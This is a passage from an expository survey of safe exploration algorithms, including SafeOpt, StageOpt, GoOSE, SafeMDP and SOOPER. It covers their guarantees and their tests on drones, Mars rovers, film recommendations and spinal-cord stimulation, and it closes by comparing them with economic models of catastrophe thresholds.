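The other half of the proof divides the run into stages that end whenever the safe set grows. Within a stage, the sets of possible maximizers and expanders can only shrink, and SafeOpt always tries the choice with the widest interval among them. After n trials in a stage, that interval is at most √(Cβγ/n) wide, so Cβγ/ε² trials narrow it to ε. By then the learner knows the possible expanders well enough that either a new choice passes the test or no choice reachable at accuracy ε is left to add. Each enlargement adds at least one choice, so there are at most N + 1 stages. Multiplying the number of stages by the trials per stage gives the bound on t*.

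The theorem requires very wide intervals. It sets β to 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ), so at the tenth trial, with δ at 0.05 and γ at only 1, the margin is more than 200 standard deviations. Experimenters use much narrower intervals.

### Tests on functions, films and spinal cords

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two simpler algorithms. GP-UCB, an ordinary bandit method, always tries the choice whose confidence interval has the highest upper end, whether or not that choice is safe. Safe-UCB follows the same rule within the safe set, so it never tries a choice just to enlarge that set.

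The first experiment used 100 random functions drawn from a Gaussian process on a square grid of 2,500 points. Each algorithm ran for 100 trials from each of 100 random safe starting points per function. On average, SafeOpt ended closer to the best reachable value than Safe-UCB. In some runs, Safe-UCB got stuck at a local optimum because it didn't sample low-scoring points at the edge of the safe set, which would have expanded the set to include better points. Both methods rarely sampled points below the safety threshold. GP-UCB often did, and it also found higher values than the safe methods could reach.

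The film test used the MovieLens dataset, which has 943 people's ratings of 1,682 films on a scale from 1 to 5. Sui and colleagues set the threshold at the average rating, and the algorithms could recommend only films that the person had rated. For one viewer who had given *Return of the Jedi* a 5, SafeOpt's first four suggestions were *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth suggestion, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. Over 300 trials, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely made unsafe recommendations, and SafeOpt reached slightly more films.

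The medical test used recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries, covering 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. A configuration was safe if it produced a response above a set level. GP-UCB soon violated this requirement. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored much of the reachable set safely, and their average response was higher than GP-UCB's because they wasted fewer trials on bad configurations.

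These tests support using a certified safe set more strongly than they support SafeOpt's rule for choosing within it. Safe-UCB did almost as well as SafeOpt on the films and the rat data. SafeOpt's advantage was clearest on the random functions, which Sui and colleagues had drawn from the same kind of model that SafeOpt assumes.

### Tuning a flying robot

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot, a small four-rotor drone. The algorithm was used to tune two numbers that determine how strongly the drone reacts to its position error and its speed. In each five-second trial the drone had to move one metre, and the score penalised position error, speed, tilt and control effort. The algorithm could choose from 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly have crashed the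 drone.

The starting controller was stable but slow. The safety threshold had to be lower than this controller's score, because if the two had been equal, the algorithm could not have certified any neighbouring settings as safe. The first few trials stayed close to the starting settings, later ones spread out to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones concentrated near the best settings. After 30 trials, the algorithm had found a fast, smooth controller without trying any unsafe settings. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have begun with settings that make the drone unstable.

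Berkenkamp and colleagues also dropped the Lipschitz constant, which is hard to choose in practice, and counted a choice as safe if the lower end of its interval is above the threshold. The Gaussian process already assumes that nearby choices have similar values, so one high reading raises the lower end for its neighbours. For example, a common smooth model might have a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, with a threshold of 0 and a margin of two standard deviations. Its length scale is the distance over which values tend to change substantially. After a noise-free reading of 2, the lower end half a length scale away is about 0.8, so that choice is safe. A full length scale away, the lower end is about −0.4, so the learner needs more evidence before trying that choice.

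In this first experiment, a single score measured both performance and safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) allows any number of separate safety measures, g₁, g₂ and so on, each of which must stay at or above 0. A choice enters the safe set only if it passes the test for every measure. The paper proves a version of the SafeOpt theorem for this method. Without the Lipschitz constant, the algorithm is still guaranteed to be safe, but not to explore everything it could reach.

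A crash in a second task showed why safety needs to be measured separately from performance. The researchers scored a more complex controller on how closely the drone followed its target position, and at first they set a safety limit only on that score. The algorithm moved towards very aggressive settings, which follow the target closely but amplify errors in the sensor readings, and the drone crashed. The researchers then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate, and the algorithm stopped enlarging the safe set before it reached the dangerous settings.

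The researchers also used slow flights to prepare for fast ones. The drone first learned to fly a circle with a radius of one metre at 1 metre per second. They then added speed to the model as a variable, so that readings at one speed also gave information about slightly higher speeds. They always chose the highest speed for which the model could certify a setting as safe, and in this way safely raised the speed to 1.8 metres per second. At higher speeds, the drone would have strayed too far from the circle. The best settings were aggressive at low speed and gentler at high speed.

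These experiments used a margin of two standard deviations. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a fixed margin like this roughly limits the chance of failure at each trial, whereas the theorem limits it over the whole run.

### StageOpt: expand first, then optimize

SafeOpt picks the point with the widest confidence interval among the possible maximizers and expanders. The widths are comparable when all the intervals are in the same units. If safety is measured as a temperature and success as grip force, the comparison depends on the choice of units, and a change of scale can make the algorithm give too little weight to one of the two.

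*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) presents StageOpt, which avoids the comparison by splitting the run into two stages. In the first stage, it repeatedly tries the possible expander with the widest interval until the safe set stops growing. In the second, it looks for the best choice within that set, using GP-UCB or another standard method. A clinician could ask only whether the stimulation is comfortable in the first stage, and start measuring its benefits in the second.

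The theorem for StageOpt has a part for each stage: the first stage certifies the reachable set in a limited number of trials, and the second comes within a chosen distance of the best value. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues also use a tighter formula for the margin,

B + s · √(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)))

where B is again a bound on complexity and s describes the size of the noise. With B at 2, s at 0.1, γ at 10 and δ at 0.05, the margin comes to about 2.5 standard deviations, which is close to what experimenters use anyway.

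In tests on random functions over a grid of 625 points, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good choices sooner. Both methods ran for 100 trials from ten starting points on each of 30 sets of functions. An older method, also tested, limits the risk at each trial separately. Keeping its total risk over 100 trials at 10% required a limit of 0.1% per trial, which was so strict that the method missed the best choice.

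The researchers then tried StageOpt on a patient with paralysis in all four limbs, in 564 trials of hand grip over ten weeks. The algorithm chose stimulation patterns for 32 electrodes, using the patient's responses to compare each pattern with the one before it. It never tried an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns outperformed the best one they had found. But the researchers point out that the method assumes the patient's response to a given pattern stays the same over time. The study also had only one patient and no comparison group, so some of the later improvement could have come from ten weeks of practice.

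### GoOSE: learn about safety only where it matters

Both SafeOpt and StageOpt try to certify as many choices as they can, even when the best choice is already in the safe set. In the example with g(x) = 0.6 − x, suppose the most useful choice is 0.2. The first trial certifies everything up to 0.3, so the learner could settle on 0.2 without expanding the safe set further. SafeOpt would keep testing choices closer to 0.6, because those near the edge of the safe set remain possible expanders.

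Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed a method called GoOSE that avoids this waste. It works as an addition to any ordinary optimization algorithm, which they call the oracle, and it keeps two sets. The pessimistic set contains what the learner can certify now, using the lower ends of the intervals. The optimistic set contains everything that might still prove safe, using the upper ends:

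x′ can join the pessimistic set if ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0 for some x in it

x′ can join the optimistic set if u(x) − L · d(x, x′) − ε ≥ 0 for some x in it

The oracle suggests a choice from the optimistic set. If the choice is also in the pessimistic set, the learner tries it. If not, GoOSE takes readings at safe choices that could help certify the suggestion or an intermediate choice on the way to it. Eventually the suggestion either enters the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic one. If it drops out, the oracle has to suggest another choice. In the example, if the oracle never suggests anything above 0.3, GoOSE never uses a trial to find out whether 0.4 is safe.

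GoOSE has the same safety guarantee as before, with probability at least 1 − δ. In the worst case, when the oracle's suggestions require it, GoOSE explores as much as the other methods. Its bound on the number of readings has the same form as theirs, but in practice it usually needs fewer. Turchetta and colleagues compared the three methods on random functions of one and two variables, and GoOSE approached the best safe value fastest. Its advantage was larger with two variables because the safe set has a longer boundary, and the other methods run more trials along it.

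GoOSE also works when a choice limits what the learner can try next. The researchers simulated a rover that had to find a route to a target across real Martian terrain, at 16 sites, without attempting slopes above 25 degrees. To find its first safe route, GoOSE needed 30% as many readings as an earlier method that explores the entire safe area regardless of the target, and its total travel was 12.7% of that method's. A third algorithm travelled even less, at 0.7%, but it needed somewhat more readings and far more computation than GoOSE, and it is not guaranteed to find a route when one exists.

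### Choosing trials by what they reveal

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE all choose, from a restricted set, the point whose value is most uncertain. This is an indirect way to learn about safety. If two points at the edge of the safe set are equally uncertain but the sensor is much noisier at one of them, measuring at the noisier point would provide little information about the safety of points beyond the edge. A rule based only on uncertainty would still rank the two points equally.

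*Information-theoretic* methods measure directly how much a trial would reveal. The idea comes from *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022), and Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, developed it into a full optimization method. They treat the safety of an untried choice z as a yes-or-no question. If the model gives z a probability p of being unsafe, the uncertainty about the answer is its entropy:

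H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at about 0.69, when p is one half, and it falls to about 0.20 when p is 5% or 95%. The value of a trial at x for learning about z is the expected reduction:

information gain = H before the trial − average H after it

where the average covers all the readings the trial might produce. The algorithm looks for the safe x and the choice z, anywhere on the map, that give the largest gain. A reading that would move the probability for z from 50% to 5% is worth about 0.49. A trial next to a point that the learner has already measured accurately is worth almost nothing. The exact average is too hard to compute, so Bottero and colleagues use an approximation with a simple formula.

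A second score measures how much a trial would reveal about the highest value within the safe set. The algorithm runs the trial that scores highest on either measure. Bottero and colleagues show why both scores are needed, using an example in which the best choice lies beyond the right-hand edge of the starting set. The second score alone kept the trials near the left-hand edge, where the best value in the current set seemed to be, and the set never grew far enough to the right. The first score alone would have spent many trials measuring the boundary precisely before turning to the interior.

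The method doesn't need a Lipschitz constant or a finite list of choices. Bottero and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it stays safe, certifies the whole region that the Gaussian process allows it to reach, and learns the best value there to any desired accuracy. In their experiments, it needed less data than earlier methods.

### Safety compared with an existing treatment

By 2026, engineers had used SafeOpt and its variants on drones, rotating drives, a pendulum and a walking robot, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*. In industrial use, the results do not always match the theorem. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites a study of isotope separation in which safe Bayesian optimization cut breaches of the limits by about 80% but did not eliminate them.

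*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) uses a method that allows a limited share of breaches from the start. The user sets an acceptable breach rate α, and the algorithm widens its intervals when breaches become too frequent and narrows them when they are rare. The rate α differs from the failure allowance δ in SafeOpt. In a trial with 1,000 patients, an α of 1% permits ten breaches, while a δ of 1% permits a 1% chance of any breach.

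Their contribution concerns treatments that must not be much worse than the standard one. A doctor who gives a patient a new drug sees how the patient does on it, but never sees how the same patient would have done on the old drug. The safety measure therefore contains a quantity that nobody can observe. Avery and colleagues estimate it from earlier patients and take a cautious upper bound U, which is too low with probability at most ε. Here ε is a probability, not an accuracy. The new treatment passes if

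outcome − U + ω ≥ 0

where ω is how much worse the user is prepared to let it be. Because the bound itself sometimes fails, the algorithm aims for a stricter rate of breaches, (α − ε)/(1 − ε). For an overall limit of 5% and an ε of 1%, it aims for about 4%. If the safety measure contains four such estimates, each with an ε of 1%, the target falls to about 1%.

Avery and colleagues tested SafeOpt-CPC on a simulated chemical reaction and on the MovieLens ratings. In the simulation, the algorithm chose the temperature and acidity to increase the yield, while keeping a safety measure close to what a standard recipe would achieve. On MovieLens, it looked for less popular films that a viewer would rate nearly as highly as a popular standard choice. In both tests, the rate of breaches stayed below the chosen limit, whereas ordinary Bayesian optimization far exceeded it. Most of the breaches that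 SafeOpt-CPC detected were false alarms, because it compares each outcome with a cautious estimate of the standard outcome.

SafeOpt-CPC's caution also limited its results. When Avery and colleagues set a small tolerance ω, the algorithm often fell back on the standard choice. With a larger tolerance, it did so less often and found better results.

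## How does a reinforcement learner make sure it can return?

SafeOpt can try any setting it has certified as safe, whatever it tried last. A robot exploring a landscape has less freedom, because each move determines where it can go next, and a place that is harmless in itself may have no way out. Such problems belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. To explore safely, the agent has to plan how to get back as well as where to go.

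### Why traps defeat ordinary exploration

Ordinary exploration methods give the agent a bonus for trying what it does not know. R-MAX, a well-known example, adds the largest possible reward to every transition that the agent has not yet observed often enough, so the agent plans as if unfamiliar actions led to high rewards. It either collects those rewards or learns that the actions yield less, at which point the bonus disappears. The agent can be wrong about only a limited number of transitions, so it eventually performs almost as well as it would with full knowledge.

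This argument depends on the agent being able to recover from each mistake, which it can always do in an ergodic environment. If the environment has traps, an unexplored trap carries the same bonus as any other unexplored state, so the agent heads for it and, once inside, learns nothing more. If each unfamiliar square had a one in ten chance of being a pit, an agent that set out to enter twenty of these squares would have a 12% chance of avoiding every pit.

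In this section, "ergodic" means only that the agent can get from any state to any other. The word has a second meaning in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), which is mainly about reward processes. A reward process is non-ergodic when the average reward along one long run can differ from the average across many runs.

### The return condition

Moldovan and Abbeel require a high probability that the agent can get home whenever an operator recalls it. Their full condition separates the outbound policy, which the agent follows until the recall at a random time T, from the return policy that it follows afterwards. The agent does not know exactly how the environment works, so it considers many possible worlds w and gives each a probability b(w). The outbound policy is acceptable if there is a single return policy for which

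Σ over w of b(w) · Σ over s of P(Sᴛ = s in w) · P(home from s in w) ≥ required level

The first probability inside the sum depends on the outbound policy, which determines where the agent is when it is recalled, and the second depends on the return policy. In an ergodic environment, every outbound policy meets the requirement at any level. In other environments, a level of exactly 1 is usually too strict, because there is nearly always some very unlikely sequence of events that could break the machine.

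The recall has the same small probability of coming at every step. In Moldovan and Abbeel's smaller experiments this is 1%, so the agent explores for about 100 steps on average before a recall. Because the condition is an average, the agent can meet it and still pass through a dangerous stretch. If there is a 90% chance that the agent is somewhere return is certain when the recall comes, and a 10% chance that it is somewhere with only a 70% chance of return, the overall probability of return is 97%.

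Their simplest example is a grid of squares, each with a height from 1 to 5. The agent can step down any drop but can climb only one level at a time. When it enters a square, it sees the heights of the neighbouring squares, and it treats all five heights as equally likely for unseen squares. In one grid, a step east would take the agent down to a square from which it could not climb straight back. The way home would lead through an unseen square south of the start, and one of the five possible heights would block it, so the step is reversible with probability 0.8. The return condition allows the step if the required probability of return is 0.8, but forbids it if the required probability is 1, even though much of the unexplored map lies in that direction.

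The agent can sometimes find out whether it can return before taking the risk. In another grid, it first rejects a diagonal route because it knows of no way back. It explores elsewhere, sees more squares, discovers a return path and then takes the route. An R-MAX explorer in the same grid gets stuck on its third move. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that safe exploration usually needs beliefs that connect different states, so that the agent can learn about a state without visiting it.

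### Definitions that fail

Listing the safe states and actions and forbidding the rest does not always work, as Moldovan and Abbeel show with an example environment. Two policies begin with the same action and both use a state called B. One then alternates between two actions and satisfies the return condition at 0.8. The other keeps repeating a third action and is certain to end in a state it cannot leave. B would have to be listed as either safe or unsafe, but the danger depends on what the agent does there and how often. Similarly, a climber who has a 2% chance of slipping off a ledge each minute is fairly safe there for one minute but will eventually fall to their death if they stay.

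Another possible definition requires only that a way back exists in every possible world. Suppose the way back from B leads through U in one world and through L in another, and the agent thinks both worlds equally likely. A return route certainly exists, so the step to B counts as safe under this definition. But once at B, the agent has to guess which route is right and has only an even chance of getting home. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require one return policy for all the worlds together.

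Replacing the many possible worlds with their average can also make an agent overestimate its chance of returning, because the average treats uncertainty about a fixed fact as new randomness on every attempt. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. The agent has a 50% chance of getting home, however many times it tries the gate. In the average world, each attempt succeeds independently half the time, so the agent has a 99.9% chance of getting through within ten attempts.

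### A stricter condition that a computer can check

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy satisfies the return condition is NP-hard in general. This means that an efficient method for deciding it would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Their proof uses one of these problems, 3SAT, which is to decide whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause contains three statements and is satisfied if at least one of them is true.

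They turn the list into an environment. The way home passes through one stage for each clause, and each stage offers three states, one for each statement in the clause. The agent can move on from a state only if its statement is true. The agent considers every combination of true and false equally likely, so it has some chance of returning exactly when at least one combination satisfies the whole list. Anyone who could always tell whether the agent had a chance of returning could therefore solve 3SAT.

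To get round this, Moldovan and Abbeel use the average world after all, but subtract a penalty wherever the possible worlds disagree. For an action a in state s, the penalty is

σ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of E[min(0, P(s′) − p(s′))]

where P(s′) is the unknown true probability of moving to s′, p(s′) is its average over the agent's beliefs, and E is also an average over those beliefs. The penalty is zero if the agent knows how the action works and negative otherwise. They prove that the penalised value never exceeds the true return probability, so a policy that passes the new test also satisfies the original condition.

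The gate shows how the penalty works. If the agent believes that the gate is open with probability p, the penalty for trying it is −2p(1 − p). In the average world a failed attempt leaves the agent free to try again, so the estimated return probability v satisfies

v = p + (1 − p)v − 2p(1 − p)

which gives v = 2p − 1. Without the penalty, v would be 1, the mistake described above. With it, the estimated chance of failure is 2(1 − p), exactly twice the true chance. When p is 0.8, as for the step east in the grid, the estimate is 0.6. The original condition allows that step at a required level of 0.8, but the algorithm takes it only at about 0.6 or below.

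Before each move, the algorithm uses standard methods to solve two planning problems efficiently. It first finds the return policy with the highest penalised chance of getting home from every state. Then it finds the outbound policy with the largest exploration bonus among those that meet the required level. After the move, the agent updates its beliefs and plans again, with its current state as the new home.

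### A simulated rover on Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, which they divided into squares 20 metres wide. Their simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. Images from orbit gave it rough information about the terrain, and it could measure nearby heights much more accurately than distant ones. They measured exploration by how much the entropy, or total uncertainty about the heights, fell over 15,000 steps.

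| Required return probability | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even at the strictest of the three safety levels, the rover learned more than twice as much as the unrestricted one. A safety level of 1 was impossible on this terrain. A rover that used the average world without the penalty did as badly as the unrestricted one, even with the safety level set at 0.98. The safety requirement also increased the share of squares explored in randomly generated grids, because the agent spent less time in traps.

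The rover learned most at 0.70, but results from one map cannot show how often such a loose requirement would leave a rover trapped. The requirement also applies separately to each new plan, because the home state moves with the agent. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) warn that a high probability of safety at each step does not guarantee safety over the whole run, because the agent will eventually do something dangerous if the run is long enough.

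### Certified places with a certified way back

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combines the return requirement with SafeOpt's way of certifying choices to get a guarantee for the whole run. It assumes that the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Each state s has a safety value r(s), which must not fall below the threshold h. The agent can take noisy readings of this value and use a Gaussian process and a Lipschitz constant to infer the safety of nearby states.

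Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the set it may visit only if the state passes three tests. The tests correspond to three operators, each of which starts from a set S of states that the agent can already visit safely. R_safe is SafeOpt's one-step reachability operator applied to states, with r in place of f. The other two deal with movement:

- R_reach(S) = S ∪ {s : some action leads from a state in S to s}
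- R_ret(A, S) = S ∪ {s in A : some action leads from s into S}

R_reach contains the states that the agent can enter in one move. R_ret contains the states in a set A from which one move leads back to S. A return may take several moves, so Turchetta and colleagues apply this operator repeatedly until it adds nothing new, and write the result with a bar. In one round, the set can grow to

R(S) = R_safe(S) ∩ R_reach(S) ∩ R̄_ret(R_safe(S), S)

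The last part requires a way back that passes only through states the agent can certify. Suppose a rover is at its camp and considers four places:

| Place | Certified safe | One move away | Certified way back | Rover may go there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle slope | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Crater floor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Distant plateau | yes | no | yes | not yet |
| Boulder field | no | yes | yes | no |

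The crater floor may be perfectly flat. SafeMDP still excludes it, because the rover has no certified way up the crater wall.

Like SafeOpt, the algorithm uses confidence intervals because the true safety values are unknown. It picks the possible expander with the widest interval, follows the shortest safe path there, takes a reading and updates the sets. Turchetta and colleagues prove that such a path always exists if the agent can travel safely between any two states in the seed set.

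Their main theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, both that the agent never enters an unsafe state during the run and that, after a limited number of readings, it has certified every state it could safely reach with knowledge accurate to ε. The limit on readings has the same form as SafeOpt's, with the number of reachable states in place of the number of choices. It doesn't include moves, and the agent may have to travel a long way between readings.

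SafeMDP needs much less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method because it checks for a way back by searching a known map. But it cannot represent moves that end in the wrong place, such as when a wheel slips. Moldovan and Abbeel's method allows for random moves and uncertainty about how the environment works, although Roderick and colleagues note that the method's agent must already know how to predict the effects of its actions from each state's visible features.

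Turchetta and colleagues also tested SafeMDP on Mars terrain measuring 120 by 70 metres, with a hill that the rover could not climb and a crater that it could not leave. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the researchers set the safety limit at 25. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without entering the crater. When they removed the requirement of a way back, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. When they kept that requirement but removed the safety limit, the algorithm treated every place as one the rover could return from, and the rover crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted a slope that was too steep. A version that kept both requirements but did not look for readings that would enlarge the safe set was safe, but explored only a small part of the area.

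These experiments used a fixed margin of uncertainty that was narrower than the theorem requires. So, like the drone experiments with SafeOpt, they aimed for safety in each round rather than over the whole run.

A Gaussian process becomes slow as readings accumulate, since its computing time grows with the cube of their number. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, keep the tests for reaching and returning but replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby readings. Each reading then takes the same time to process, however many came before. The margin of error is

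L · λ + a term for noise

where λ is the radius within which readings count as nearby. More readings shrink the noise term but not the first term, which was 0.08 in their experiments. On Mars terrain the method spent 0.79 seconds of computing time on exploration and never broke the safety limit. An earlier method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and broke it once. The new method saves computing time but needs more readings to enlarge the safe set.

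### When the agent cannot control where it lands

When a move's outcome is random, it is harder to certify that the agent can safely reach a state and return. A rover on sand may aim for one square and skid into another. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the tests to this case, for an agent that knows the probabilities of each move's outcomes but not which states are safe.

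The return test starts with all the states the agent can certify as safe. It keeps a state only if some action there has a positive chance of moving the agent closer to the previous safe set and no chance of taking it outside the certified states. Removing one state can leave another without a safe action, so the test repeats until nothing changes. The agent is certain to return eventually from any state that remains. If each attempt to return has a 10% chance of success and a failed attempt does no harm, the chance of success within 50 attempts is over 99%.

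The agent must pass a similar test on the way out. It may aim for a new state only if every state it could land in is safe and has a way back. Both tests require a limited number of separate states. Shinde and colleagues drop the return requirement for continuous spaces, where the sets of states are hard to track. Their robot still avoids places that look unsafe, but it may get stuck before finishing its task.

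Roderick and colleagues go further and let the agent start without knowing the probabilities. It learns them from analogies, as a tightrope walker might practise on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. Someone has to tell the agent which situations correspond and by how much their effects can differ. If T is the true probability of each outcome and s̃, ã are the practice state and action, the agent receives a bound Δ such that

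Σ over s′ of |T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, matching outcome)| ≤ Δ

When Δ is zero, everything the agent learns on the practice rope also holds on the real one. Roderick and colleagues count a state and action as safe only if the agent can then return to its initial safe set with probability 1, without taking a dangerous action on the way. This rules out "safe islands", where the agent would be unharmed but trapped, and so might perform badly forever. They prove that, if the analogies are correct, then with high probability the agent stays safe over the whole run and performs almost as well as the best safe policy in all but a limited number of steps.

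### How far exploration can go

With enough readings, SafeMDP certifies everything that its assumptions allow it to reach. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies the corresponding limit for an agent that doesn't know where its actions lead. The agent starts with a model that gives a set of possible next states, including the true one, for each state and action. A feasible zone is a collection of states and actions that meet the safety limits and never lead outside the zone, whichever possible next state occurs.

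The zone and the model depend on each other. A more precise model allows a larger zone, and a larger zone provides more data for the model. The algorithm alternates between them:

1. It finds the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. It tries every action in the zone and records where each one leads.
3. It uses a Lipschitz constant to rule out next states, inside and outside the zone, that are incompatible with the data.

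Yang and colleagues prove that the process reaches an equilibrium in which the zone is as large as the model allows and the model is as precise as data from the zone can make it. Each update can only remove possible next states from the model, so a feasible zone stays feasible and the next one is at least as large. With finitely many states and actions, these changes must eventually stop. They also show that the zone can grow only if data from inside it reduce the uncertainty outside it, so some assumption about continuity is necessary.

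The equilibrium may be smaller than the zone the agent could use if it knew the environment perfectly. In simulations with no safety violations, the algorithm found all of the true zone for an object pushed along a line, 96% of it for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, and 52% for a pendulum. The pendulum result may also reflect a shortcut in the third step, since ruling out every incompatible state is NP-hard.

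Small changes in the assumptions had large effects. For the object on a line, the true Lipschitz constant is 1.73. When Yang and colleagues gave the algorithm a value of 1.90, it still found the whole zone, though more slowly. With a value of 2.00, it found only 1.08% of the zone. The result also depended on how much the agent knew at the start. When it started with exact knowledge of the standard region around the resting point, it found the whole zone, but with a smaller region it found less than 1%.

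A feasible zone doesn't have to include a way for the agent to return. A pit qualifies if the agent can circle in it safely forever. Yang and colleagues can accept this because they assume that the experimenter can start a new trial from any state.

### A fallback policy in place of a way home

Some machines already have a cautious policy that works, perhaps from a simulator or from earlier data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a policy as a fallback in a method called SOOPER. They define safety by a budget for the expected total cost of an episode, where the cost might come from hitting obstacles. Before each action, SOOPER adds up

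cost so far + cautious estimate of the cost of taking this action and then following the fallback

If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the fallback takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the agent may take an action whose estimated future cost is 5, but not one whose estimate is 7. (The actual method discounts later costs.)

The agent plans its exploration in a learned simulation. The simulation ends whenever the fallback would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of what the fallback would earn as its reward. This gives the agent an incentive to find safe behaviour that earns more than the fallback. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode stays within the budget. They also prove that the average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes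 grows.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within its safety budget throughout training and ended with about twice the fallback's reward. But each episode ended with a reset to a new starting position. They leave open how to extend the method to an agent that learns in a single run without resets.

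## Which parts of the two approaches correspond, and which do not?

A rover that stays inside its certified area and a planner who keeps the stock at or below its record level both choose only what past evidence has shown to be safe. Other parts of the two approaches correspond less closely, and some are similar only in wording.

| Threshold models | Safe exploration | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
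| Record level | Safe set | Exact, if the threshold is fixed and catastrophes follow at once | Survival proves every level up to the record safe, and nothing above it |
| Prior over the threshold | Smoothness assumptions | Partial | Both connect tried choices with untried ones, but a prior usually gives only the odds of the next step, while a slope bound can prove it safe |
| Damage | Failure allowance | Partial | Both restrain exploration, and an allowance implies a damage, but the implied figure changes with the gain and the prior |
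| Stopping point | Limit of reachability | Only verbal | The planner could go further and chooses not to, while the learner cannot certify anything further |
| Lowering the stock | Returning home | Only verbal | Lowering the stock does not undo a crossing |

Diekert uses nearly the same language as SafeOpt. He describes the planner's position by the upper bound of a "safe consumption possibility set", which, like SafeOpt's safe set, can grow but never shrink. The two sets no longer correspond if catastrophes take time to appear, because the planner is then unsure whether even the levels the stock has already reached are safe.

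The prior and the smoothness assumptions are more similar than they look, because a Gaussian process is also a prior, over whole functions instead of a single number. If each of those functions crosses the safety limit at some point, beliefs about the function imply beliefs about the threshold. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (Lee, 2026) makes this kind of conversion for cancer drug trials, with a different model of the function. It models the whole curve relating dose to toxicity and derives a probability distribution for the maximum tolerated dose, which is the highest dose at which the chance of a severe toxic reaction stays within an accepted limit.

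The conversion loses information. Two curves can reach the limit at the same dose but rise at different rates, and a reading at a low dose would help to tell them apart. As Lee points out, the distribution of the maximum tolerated dose is therefore not enough to predict the next patients' readings. The planner's prior F is similarly limited, because it describes where the threshold might be but not how conditions change on the way there.

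The planner's stopping point and SafeOpt's limit of reachability respond to different changes. The planner goes further if a catastrophe would do less damage, but this does not affect SafeOpt's limit. A more accurate sensor moves SafeOpt's limit outwards, and this has no equivalent for a planner who observes only whether a catastrophe has occurred.

### Survival and graded readings

Suppose that the planner learns only whether the catastrophe has happened, and that the prior has positive density just above the record level. Every further increase then carries some risk, however many earlier steps the planner has survived. For a planner who starts below every possible threshold, the risk of the whole climb to a level s is F(s). With a failure allowance of δ, the planner can therefore climb only to the level where F equals δ. Under a uniform prior between 0 and 1, a 5% allowance stops the planner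 at 0.05, and a zero allowance permits no increase.

The exception is a prior that gives some range of thresholds zero probability. If the planner is sure that the threshold does not lie between 0 and 0.1, moving from 0 to 0.1 carries no risk. But the planner had this certainty from the start and did not gain it by exploring.

Graded readings can create such gaps during exploration. In the SafeOpt example, the true boundary was at 0.6, and the safety value could change by at most 2 per unit. A reading of 0.6 at the starting point proved that the boundary could not lie below 0.3. In the planner's terms, this made the hazard rate zero from 0 to 0.3 before the learner had gone there. Survival rules out a threshold only at levels the planner has already reached. A learner with accurate readings and a valid slope bound can therefore approach 0.6 without risk, while a planner facing the same boundary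 with a uniform prior and a 5% allowance has to stop at 0.05.

Reducing the failure allowance δ also has different effects in the two settings. A smaller δ widens SafeOpt's intervals, so the learner needs more trials, but the theorem of Sui and colleagues guarantees the same reachable set for any δ above zero. For the planner, cutting δ from 5% to 1% lowers the highest permitted level from 0.05 to 0.01, and no number of further observations at those levels can raise it again.

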